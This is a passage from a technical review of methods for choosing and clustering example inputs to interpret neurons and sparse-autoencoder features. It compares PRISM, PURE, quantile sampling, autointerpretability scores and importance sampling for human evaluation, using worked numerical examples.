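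Oddly, the least influential documents did better than random ones with DataInf and LESS. Schoenegger and Roth argue that such documents are the least likely to push the model away from its original output. A simpler explanation may be the size of their gradients. Because the weights must add up to 1, documents with large gradients in irrelevant directions produce a large error, while documents with tiny gradients produce an approximation close to zero and a score close to 0, whatever they are about. The researchers tried other limits on the weights, including dropping that requirement, and the rankings did not change substantially. This counts against the gradient explanation, but they describe those tests as preliminary.

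They also checked the score by training each model for one step on the selected documents and measuring whether its original output became more likely than after training on random documents. This second measure had a correlation of only 0.09 with the score over all selections, but 0.58 among selections that scored above 0. They take the higher correlation as support for their score.

This support looks narrower when the results are split by method. For selections above 0, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.53 with BM25, but between −0.06 and −0.42 with DataInf and LESS. The score agreed with the training test for documents chosen by shared words, but not for those chosen by estimated influence. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show that people understand an output better when the documents are less redundant.

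Applied to a feature, the same rule would choose examples for coverage from the 100 with the highest activation. This would remove repetition from the usual display, but it could not find a weaker sense whose examples all rank below the top 100. For the neuron in which 500 cats rank above the first car, it would choose a more varied set of cats but no cars.

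## Clustering the inputs that activate a neuron

Another way to choose examples is to sort a feature's activating inputs into groups, then show or describe each group separately. For a feature that activates on both cats and cars, a top-k display includes a car only if it ranks in the top k among all the cats and cars. If cats and cars form separate groups, a car only has to rank highly among the cars.

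Most methods in this section group examples with k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k groups regardless of how many senses the feature has.

### Ten pictures of a bell pepper

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used clustering to improve synthetic pictures of what activates a neuron. The usual method, activation maximization, starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step to raise the neuron's activation, with penalties for unnatural-looking images. If a neuron responds to both red and green peppers, the method has no way to select one, and it may mix fragments of both.

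The researchers studied an image-recognition network that had learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Its last layer has one neuron per class. For the bell pepper neuron, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs with that label and followed these steps:

1. Record the 4,096 activations that each photograph produces in the layer before the last.
2. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most.
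3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each cluster's centre.
6. Run activation maximization from this blurred average instead of from random pixels.

The resulting pictures include a single red pepper on a white background, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the grocery store neuron, the same steps produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park.

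These clusters are mostly facets of one category, because every photograph in the pool already had the same label. Clustering photographs of bell peppers, for example, could only separate them into kinds of bell pepper. A shopfront and a row of artichokes look nothing alike, but both belong to the grocery store category that the neuron was trained to respond to, whereas cats and cars share no such category.

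The boundary is not perfectly sharp. For some of the synthetic grocery store pictures, the network's confidence was higher for custard apple or fig than for grocery store. A picture can also fail to represent its cluster. When the researchers started from photographs of stuffed peppers, the procedure generated whole peppers.

### Neurons without a label

Neurons in earlier layers have no class label to determine which images to cluster, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each neuron most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, while those in later layers responded to increasingly varied images.

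One neuron responded to turtles, scuba divers and sharks, which suggests the concept "something underwater", but its clusters also contained bells, human faces and trucks. The synthetic pictures did not explain this, because nearly all of them resembled a turtle with goggles, even when the procedure started from faces or vehicles. The neuron might detect round outlines, which goggles and wheels share, or it might respond to several distinct concepts, one of which dominates the optimization. Two methods for highlighting the responsible pixels did not settle the question. Showing real photographs from each cluster is safer here, since they at least reveal that trucks activate the neuron.

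A large pool also includes inputs that a reader may not want to treat as evidence of separate senses. The ostrich neuron had clusters of lizards and of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The dataset has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so only about 50 show ostriches, and about 950 of the neuron's top 1,000 images must show something else. Many of these may activate the neuron because they slightly resemble ostriches to the network.

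### PRISM: five descriptions for each feature

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, applied clustering to language models and replaced the synthetic pictures with written descriptions. Their method, PRISM, runs 512-token excerpts of web text through a model and averages a feature's activation over each one. It then selects 1,000 excerpts at even intervals between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these averages.

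K-means divides the embeddings of these excerpts into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, then describes each cluster from its 20 excerpts with the highest average activation. Brackets mark the most active tokens in these excerpts. The five descriptions are therefore based on 100 of the 1,000 excerpts.

For one neuron in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 XL, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. OpenAI had listed this neuron as possibly monosemantic, while Kopf and colleagues present it as responding to several concepts. But the sentence "I spent a week in Rome and loved it" fits all three descriptions, so they may describe the same inputs in different ways.

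Two steps in PRISM make such overlap more likely. First, averaging favours features that are weakly active throughout an excerpt. An activation of 10 on a single token raises a 512-token average by only 0.02, while an activation of 0.1 on every token raises it by 0.1. Second, the embedding represents the whole excerpt, so k-means may separate recipes from court reports even if the neuron responded to the same word in both.

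Some clusters seem to have had no common theme. One description of a GPT-2 XL neuron lists the health benefits of avocados, tools for testing colours, reptile parasites and teriyaki chicken wings.

### Measuring how different the descriptions are

PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average similarity between a feature's five descriptions. If s₁ … s₅ are the embeddings of the descriptions, the score is

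(1/10) Σ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where the sum is over the ten pairs and cos is the inner product after scaling each vector to length 1. A low score means the feature is more polysemantic.

Suppose two descriptions have similarity 1 if they name the same sense and 0 otherwise. A feature with one sense scores 1, and a feature with five senses scores 0. A feature with two senses scores 0.4 if three descriptions name one sense and two name the other, but 0.6 if the split is four to one. The score therefore depends on both the number of senses and how k-means divides the examples.

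Facets and bad descriptions can also lower the score. As a check, Kopf and colleagues calculated the score for random sets of descriptions. The descriptions in these sets were usually much less similar to one another than a feature's own descriptions. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, however, the real scores were often close to the random ones. The researchers think this means the Llama descriptions are more diverse, but it could also mean that many of them are wrong.

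They also compared the score with human judgement. One co-author read the clusters for six features without seeing Gemini's descriptions, labelled each cluster, and rated how consistent the five labels were. For a neuron that responded to units of time, the co-author's labels mostly matched Gemini's descriptions. For a more varied neuron, both included special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author's labels also included "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini's descriptions had recollection and personal experiences.

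Kopf and colleagues call the correlation between the ratings and the scores high. With six cases, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.99. The co-author saw examples that PRISM had already clustered, so the exercise tests the labels and the score but not whether the clusters are right. Even coherent clusters would not prove that the model uses them, since annotators also found coherent groups for random directions in BERT.

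### One good description out of five

To test a description, the researchers asked Gemini to write ten texts that include the described concept. They compared the feature's average activation on these texts and on 1,000 unrelated control texts. The main score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen concept text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text. A useless description would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. A second score is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the control activations, but it is hard to interpret because it varied so much between features.

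The table gives average AUCs for about 60 features per model, with 95% intervals in brackets. The single descriptions come from two earlier methods, GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other three models.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma 2 SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) |
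| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) |
| Single description | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |

The best of PRISM's five descriptions for a GPT-2 XL neuron scored far higher than the other method's single description, but PRISM had the advantage of five attempts. An average PRISM description was no better than the single one.

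Kopf and colleagues measured the effect of extra attempts by giving each neuron five descriptions of other neurons. These shuffled descriptions averaged 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five averaged 0.65. Taking the best of five therefore raises the score by about 0.13 even when the descriptions are irrelevant. If five attempts raised the single-description method's score by the same amount, it would reach 0.77.

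PRISM's 0.85 is well above the shuffled 0.65, so its descriptions contain information about these neurons. Whether clustering is responsible for its advantage over GPT-Explain is less clear, because GPT-Explain also used a different language model, GPT-4, and different examples. A fairer test would have Gemini write five descriptions from the same 1,000 excerpts without clustering them, then compare the best of those with the best of PRISM's. Choosing the best description on some of the concept texts and scoring it on others would also remove the advantage of picking a description that scored highest by chance.

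For a method that aims to find several senses, the other four descriptions matter as much as the best one. From the table, their average is (5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60 for GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 0.49 for the shuffled descriptions. For Llama neurons, the other four average 0.47, slightly worse than chance. So a typical result is one useful description and four weak ones, and a display would need to show the scores so that readers could tell which to trust.

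The AUC also cannot detect a missing sense. It measures whether texts that fit a description activate the feature, not whether the descriptions together cover the texts that activate it. Five accurate descriptions of cats would score well for the cat-and-car neuron, even though none of them covers cars.

### Weaker results for SAE features

PRISM lost its advantage on SAE features, where its best description tied with the single description for GPT-2 Small and did slightly worse for Gemma 2. The mean score for Gemma 2 was below 0.5, so the concept texts activated the features less often than chance would predict. Kopf and colleagues conclude that descriptions are more reliable for neurons than for SAE features.

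This conflicts with the results of reading examples directly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Anthropic researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet. They found the neurons significantly less interpretable than the features, because the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

The design of PRISM's test may explain part of the disagreement. SAE features are often active on only a few tokens, which have little effect on an average over many tokens. The published AUC formula also scores a pair as 0 when the concept text and the control text have the same activation, whereas the usual definition scores it as 0.5. If the software followed the published formula, every pair of texts on which an SAE feature was inactive would pull its score below 0.5. The low SAE scores are therefore poor evidence that the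 features are hard to interpret.

Clustering may also be less useful here. PRISM's descriptions of a Gemma feature were more similar to one another than its descriptions of a feature in any other model, as one would expect if these features have fewer meanings.

### Below the top 1%

Clustering also can't reveal kinds of input that are missing from the pool being clustered. If 500 cats in a collection of 50,000 pictures activate the cat-and-car neuron more strongly than any car, the top 1% consists entirely of cats, and five clusters would show five kinds of cat. Nguyen and colleagues cluster the top 2%, which would include cars.

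Kopf and colleagues tried other ranges of activation for GPT-2 XL neurons. When they sampled from the whole top quarter, the best of five again scored 0.85 and the mean was again 0.65. The wider pool did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because Gemini still received the strongest excerpts in each cluster. This is a good reason to sample more widely than the top 1%.

Descriptions from the lowest quarter scored 0.69 for the best of five and 0.53 for the mean. In another check, Gemini's descriptions of clusters of random text scored about the same, at 0.68 and 0.54.

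The AUC is biased against weak senses, so these low scores do not show that weak activations are meaningless. For example, a description could perfectly capture the inputs that activate a neuron between the 25th and 50th percentiles. If the control texts have the same range of activations as the collection, the concept texts would activate the neuron more strongly than the controls only about 37% of the time. The description would score about 0.37, worse than a random guess. A fair test would measure whether the concept texts' activations fall within the expected range.

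### Grouping inputs by what caused the activation

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group images by which neurons in the layer below caused the activation, instead of by what the images look like. They assume that each sense of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, a set of connected neurons that carries out one task. For an image that activates neuron k, they give each neuron i in the layer below an attribution

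Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative is the rate at which neuron k's activation rises with it.

Suppose that neuron k adds twice the activation of a whisker detector to that of a wheel detector and ignores a mud detector. A photograph of a muddy cat activates the three detectors at (3, 0, 4), and one of a muddy car at (0, 5, 4). The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.5, all of it due to the mud. The attributions are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), which have a similarity of 0 because the mud detector has no effect on neuron k.

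Dreyer and colleagues calculated attributions for the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer of each of three image-recognition networks, then used k-means on the attributions to divide each neuron's images into two clusters. For one neuron, one cluster showed printed letters and the other showed orcas. New images can also be assigned to a cluster, so the researchers call each cluster a "virtual neuron".

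To evaluate the clusters, each image was cropped to the part that mattered to the neuron, and similarity was measured with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. By this measure, attribution clusters were more distinct than clusters based on all the activations in the neuron's layer, whether there were two, three, four or five clusters. They were almost as distinct as clusters based on DINOv2, another image network, which was given the cropped images directly.

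CLIP is a questionable way to evaluate this method. One neuron apparently responded to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs. Clustering by attributions also fails sometimes. When many of a neuron's top images came from one class, such as lacewings, those images formed a tight cluster and all the other images went into a second cluster.

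Grouping by cause does not always distinguish facets from senses. A cat's face and its legs may activate a neuron through different lower neurons, so the method could separate them even though they belong to one concept.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, using their measure of how many contributors two inputs share. They studied features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the calculation a layer performs. They found that grouping alone may not make a pattern visible. In one cluster of texts about anatomy, the active tokens were often words such as "and" and "the". They therefore showed the language model only the active tokens and those that contributed strongly to the activation.

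The method produced extremely unclear descriptions less often than methods based on activation alone. But it combined clustering with masking, so it is hard to say how much clustering contributed.

### How many clusters?

Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters by hand and called the true number of facets an open question. Kopf and colleagues chose five as a compromise between readability and coverage. They argue that if a feature has only one sense, its five descriptions will be similar and the polysemanticity score will reflect this. That helps when there are too many clusters but not when there are too few, because a description of a cluster that mixes senses may mention only one of them.

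Dreyer and colleagues encountered this problem with neurons that seemed to have three senses, which two clusters could not separate properly. With more clusters, the images within each became more alike, but the clusters often became less distinct. They take this as a sign that most of the neurons have a single sense. In one network's layer, only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons benefited greatly from being split in two.

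A small sense can disappear even when k equals the number of senses. K-means tries to minimize the total squared distance between examples and their centres. Merging groups of n₁ and n₂ examples, with centres a distance d apart, adds

n₁n₂d² / (n₁ + n₂)

to this total. Take the neuron with 700 cat faces, 250 cat legs and 45 cars, and leave out the five oddities. If pictures of the same kind are identical, the squared distance is 0.4 between faces and legs and 2 between legs and cars. With two clusters, merging faces and legs adds 73.7, while merging legs and cars adds 76.3. The best solution therefore puts all the cats together, but only narrowly. With 40 cars instead of 45, merging legs and cars adds only 69.0, and the best solution puts the cars with the cat legs.

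Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid choosing the number of clusters by using DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters from examples with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated examples unassigned. The researcher must still choose how close two examples must be to count as neighbours. In four layers of Gemma-2-2B, DBSCAN found averages of 1.05, 4.5, 2.8 and 2.95 clusters per feature.

These numbers are not direct counts of senses. For one feature, DBSCAN found several clusters with no obvious common theme, but the contributing tokens showed that the feature responded to references to things already mentioned, such as "the former" or "this". The researchers warn that the method can separate parts of one circuit and that its settings need more study. A display of outliers could start with the examples not assigned to any cluster.

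*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about a neuron rather than the inputs that activate it. A language model writes general explanations from the neuron's strongest examples, and a second step splits them into statements with one condition each. HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to groups of different density, then clusters the statements. A language model revises one statement from each cluster up to five times, guided by how well the statement predicts the neuron's activation. On average, the method produced between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

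Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. Liu and colleagues compared this with their own method without revision, so the improvement is not evidence that the clusters are right. They compared the results with an existing method only through examples.

Some of those examples suggest that the method counts one sense several times. For a neuron that responds to place names, it gave three meanings: the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns of any kind. The first two are special cases of the third. For another neuron, one of the original explanations concerned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the method's six final meanings mentioned calculation. They were all about code symbols, comments or unfinished programs.

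## Top, random and quantile sampling compared on real features

The methods so far compare the content of examples. A simpler way to look beyond a feature's strongest examples is to use activation alone. A researcher can draw activating examples at random or use quantile sampling, which sorts them into bands by activation and takes a few from each band. Neither method needs an embedding or a kernel, and both have been compared with top-k on hundreds of real features.

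In these comparisons, language models rather than people interpret the examples. One model reads them and writes a description of the feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The accuracy of the predictions is the autointerpretability score.

### Writing and scoring a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked for a short description. They estimate that this costs $200 for a million features, so it is affordable to describe a feature several times from different examples.

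Simulation is one of several ways to score a feature description. The scoring model predicts the feature's activation on every token of some passages from the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description.

In detection, the model only predicts whether each passage activates the feature. Half of the passages usually do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. Fuzzing is a similar test for individual tokens. The model gets passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. A description's two scores can differ. In Paulo and colleagues' study, a description about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the active tokens were such verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because many inactive passages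 also contain one.

Purity measures whether the passages that most strongly activate a feature fit its description. The model rates each passage as fitting, partly fitting or not fitting, and the researchers discard the partial fits and rank the rest by activation. For each fitting passage, they calculate the share of fitting passages among those ranked at or above it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of five passages fit, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92.

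Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. They did not test purity.

### How researchers have chosen the examples

The approach goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to describe neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 from examples that activated them strongly. Later that year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic gave the describing model a set of examples from different quantiles of activation, and Paulo and colleagues adopted this sampling method.

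Most other researchers kept to the strongest examples, according to Golimblevskaia and colleagues. Even PRISM takes all its excerpts from the top percentile.

Quantile sampling can mean two different things, depending on whether the bands contain equal numbers of examples or cover equal ranges of activation. Suppose a feature has 990 examples with activations below 5 and ten between 5 and 10. If we rank them by activation, divide them into ten bands of 100 and take one example from each, we have only a 10% chance of including any of the ten strongest. If we divide them at an activation of 5 and take five from each side, half the examples shown come from the ten strongest.

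Paulo and colleagues sampled from deciles, which are bands with equal numbers of examples. On average, such a sample has the same composition as a random one, but it covers the deciles more evenly. This matters little with 40 examples, because a random draw has only a 1.5% chance of missing the top decile. With ten examples, the chance is 35%.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues favour the sparse upper end of the activation range. They sort activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, weighting each example by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of examples in its bin. A bin with 10,000 examples therefore contributes only about 1.6 times as many as a bin with 100.

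### Forty examples chosen in three ways

Paulo and colleagues described more than 500 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B using top examples, random examples or examples from each decile. They scored each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating passages. They used fuzzing, detection and an embedding score, which measures how well the similarity between the embeddings of a description and a passage separates activating passages from non-activating ones. The table gives the median scores for each sampling rule.

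| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Deciles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and decile sampling scored slightly higher than top-k on fuzzing and detection. With about 500 features, the standard error of the difference between two medians is roughly 0.01, so the fuzzing gap is probably real and the detection gap is borderline. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between features, whose scores have an interquartile range of about 0.2 under every sampling rule. Showing 40 examples instead of 10 improved scores about as much as switching from top-k to decile sampling.

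Top examples did best on the embedding score, perhaps because they lead to short topic descriptions, which embeddings match well. This score had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, so it is weaker evidence than fuzzing or detection.

Descriptions based on top examples were too narrow. They were better at rejecting non-activating passages, but the scores by decile show that their accuracy fell further on weakly activating ones.

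For one feature, the top examples seem to have hidden a sense. Given only those examples, the model described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole activation range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. If the scoring model rejected every non-activating passage when using the narrower description, it must have correctly identified only 48 of the 100 activating ones.

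For another feature, top examples worked better than random ones. They led to a description of food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on detection, while random examples led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Paulo and colleagues say that decile sampling can also produce descriptions that are too broad.

The scores show that many of the weaker examples of the food feature were also about food. To reach 0.89 on an equal mix of activating and non-activating passages, the food description must have matched at least 78 of the 100 activating ones, which came evenly from all deciles. Most of the random examples were therefore probably about food too, but the describing model failed to identify the pattern, perhaps because it is easier to see in strong examples.

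The instructions may also have contributed, because Paulo and colleagues told the model to summarize what the examples had in common and not to list possible interpretations. Examples of two unrelated senses may have only grammar in common. A person reading the same examples could write "buffers, and also Buffy", so the scores may understate how much a wider sample would help a human reader.

The experiment also covered only SAE features, so the results may not carry over to neurons.

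### Redrawing ten examples from the top 100

Random sampling gives a different set of examples each time, so the results may depend on the draw. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature, they took the 100 passages with the highest activation, then drew ten at random, generated a description and scored it, repeating the draw, description and scoring five times. In separate experiments, they changed the text collection, the describing model, the wording of the description or the type of SAE.

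They report that redrawing the examples accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores for Pythia-160M, and for 67% and 62% of the variance in purity for the two models. A table in their appendix gives 50%, 63% and 62% instead. With either set of figures, redrawing is the largest source of variance in these scores, and the type of SAE accounts for very little.

They also calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

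ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose feature A scores 0.9 and 0.7 in two draws and feature B scores 0.3 and 0.1. A is consistently better, and the estimated ICC is 0.89. If A instead scores 0.9 and 0.1 while B scores 0.3 and 0.7, their averages are equal and neither is consistently better. The estimate is then −1, which is possible because the usual formula subtracts the variation expected from noise. Researchers generally consider an ICC below 0.5 poor.

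| Score | New examples, Pythia | New examples, Apertus | New wording, Pythia | New wording, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Every score was unreliable across new draws of examples. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Choosing the most interpretable features by these scores would therefore be mostly luck.

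Different examples didn't necessarily lead to different descriptions. For one Pythia feature, all five descriptions were nearly identical, yet their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring. In support of this, simulation scores hardly changed when they rephrased a description and scored it on the same passages.

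The scores also depended on few passages. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature, so a single changed judgement moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features in each Pythia draw. For simulation, the published prompt specifies one number per passage, although the researchers define the score per token. If the true correlation is 0.5, a correlation measured over 20 passages can easily fall between 0.07 and 0.77.

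Something else seems to have changed between draws. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If only the random choice of examples had changed, averages over 239 features should differ by a few hundredths. Calculations from the published averages and standard deviations suggest that removing these common shifts would raise the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12. That is still poor, but it means a good part of the variance attributed to redrawing comes from shifts shared across features.

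The results are therefore weak evidence about polysemanticity, because noisy scoring could make the scores of a single-sense feature as unstable as those of a polysemantic one. With a polysemantic feature, the instability could come from the choice of examples. If one sense makes up a tenth of the top 100 passages, a random draw of ten misses it 33% of the time, and the description changes accordingly. To separate the two causes, researchers could score all five descriptions on the same large set of passages. If the scores still differed, the cause would be the examples, and a reader could check whether the descriptions named different senses.

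Stable scores wouldn't prove that a feature has only one sense either, because every draw came from the top 100 passages and could miss a sense that activates the feature more weakly. The pool may also have been too large for some features. In the experiment that compared text collections, only 143 of 258 Pythia features were clearly active on ten or more of the 10,000 passages. For features as rare as the other 115, most passages in a pool of 100 would activate the feature weakly or not at all.

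The instability matters less for Paulo and colleagues' comparison, which takes medians over hundreds of features and used ten times as many passages per feature as van der Ben and colleagues' detection test, so noise in individual scores largely averages out. Still, average detection scores for Pythia ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 across the five draws. That spread is almost as large as the 0.02 by which random sampling beat top-k, which is another reason not to make much of that gap.

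### Why judging only top inputs measures recall

People can also evaluate descriptions, usually by judging whether a description fits the feature's top inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the description. It does not measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature.

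They give the example of a neuron that is active on pets. The collection has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
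| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three active pictures will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because the pictures that would disprove it are missing.

Recall penalizes descriptions that are too narrow, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider a description too narrow if it names only one sense of a polysemantic neuron. But if only the top inputs count as active, recall penalizes a description only for missing senses that appear among those inputs. For the neuron whose 500 strongest pictures are all cats, "cats" gets perfect recall no matter how many pictures of cars activate it more weakly.

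Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a description of a neuron. They took the correct set of inputs for each neuron and added random inputs until the set doubled in size, which should lower a good score. Recall never fell, while correlation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of real neurons. Correlation fell for only 60% when they calculated it on half top-activating inputs and half random ones, as researchers often do to save money.

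Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to active and inactive inputs, fell for only 54%. This matters for comparing sampling rules because detection on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages is a form of balanced accuracy. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, and a description fits all of these plus 1% of the others. Its detection score is 0.995 out of 1, but only 9% of the passages it fits activate the feature.

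Detection therefore penalizes broad descriptions only lightly, and random and decile sampling tend to produce such descriptions. Descriptions based on top examples were better for ruling out inactive passages, which would count for more if the test passages reflected how rarely the features activate. Paulo and colleagues' results are good evidence that wider sampling covers more of what activates a feature, but weaker evidence that it leads to better descriptions overall.

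### Choosing images for human raters

The alternative to recall is to estimate the correlation over the whole collection, which is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having people label 50,000 images for one description of one neuron costs about $600. A smaller random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the images show ostriches, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none, in which case it can't show whether ostriches activate the neuron.

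Their solution is importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let a be the neuron's activation on an image and c its label, 1 if the description fits and 0 if not. Subtract the average from each and divide by the standard deviation to get ā and c̄. The correlation is then the average of ā × c̄ over all images. The estimate varies least if we draw image x with probability

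q(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

so that images contributing most to the average are most likely to be in the sample.

The raters have yet to provide the labels c, so the researchers guess them with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also draw a fifth of the sample uniformly, in case SigLIP is wrong. Each image has weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability of being drawn under uniform sampling and q(x) is its actual probability of being drawn. An image that is 100 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling therefore counts one hundredth as much. Because a fifth of the sample is uniform, no weight can exceed 5.

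This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy about 13-fold. Raters also gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. At that rate, rating each of the 50,000 images once would produce about 11,500 images wrongly labelled as ostriches, alongside the 50 real ones. Combining several ratings by Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability, reduced the number of ratings needed about threefold. Together, the two techniques reduced the number of ratings needed about 40-fold.

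The researchers compared five methods of describing neurons in two image-recognition networks, using 100 neurons from each. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, did best. They think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods based on language models focused on the inputs that activated each neuron most and gave overly specific descriptions, which is partly why they did no better than simpler methods.

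This agrees with the results for language models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of examples, because the methods differ in many other ways. Scoring by correlation over the whole activation range also favors a method designed to fit activations across that range. Even the best correlations were only about 0.2.

### A sample for estimation is not a display

A calculation shows a problem with using importance sampling to choose examples for a display, although the method includes inputs beyond the top ones and takes little compute.

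Suppose a collection of 50,000 pictures contains 500 cats and 50 cars, a neuron is equally active on all of them, and it is inactive on everything else. The description to be tested is "cats". If SigLIP labels every picture correctly, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Kind of picture | Number | ā × c̄ for each picture | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 500 | 94.3 | 98.8% |
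| Cars | 50 | −0.95 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 49,450 | 0.01 | 1.1% |

Cars make up one in eleven of the pictures that activate the neuron, but only one in a thousand of the sampled pictures. A sample of 180 would contain no cars about five times out of six, and drawing a fifth of the sample uniformly makes no real difference. Missing the cars would do little harm to the estimated correlation, because the true value is 0.95 and they lower it by only about 0.05 from a perfect score. But cars are the most important pictures in the collection for a reader who wants to know what activates the neuron.

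The sample also depends on the description being tested. If the description were "cars", most of the pictures would be of cars. That suits a rater judging one description, but someone who doesn't yet have a description can't use the formula.

Even with a description, the sample would mislead a reader who gave every picture equal weight. In the estimate, an ordinary picture from the uniformly sampled fifth can count several hundred times as much as a cat. A reader who sees 140 cats and a few dozen other pictures will not apply these weights as exactly as a computer does.

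*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also tested a rule that needs no guess about labels and draws each image with probability roughly proportional to ā². Its estimates were less accurate than those from sampling with SigLIP but much more accurate than those from uniform sampling. In the example, the rule would make a better display. Cats and cars activate the neuron equally, so it would draw each car as often as each cat, and a sample of 180 would contain about 16 cars. If cars activated the neuron half as strongly as cats, it would draw each car about a quarter as often as each cat, and the sample would contain only about four cars.

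## What each selection rule shows for one feature with two senses

Researchers have compared top, random and decile sampling on hundreds of real features, but have rarely tried methods that choose examples by content. A search of research papers, excluding blogs and forums, found only one that uses MMD-critic to show what a direction in a network represents, and none that uses ProtoDash or a determinantal point process (DPP) for this.

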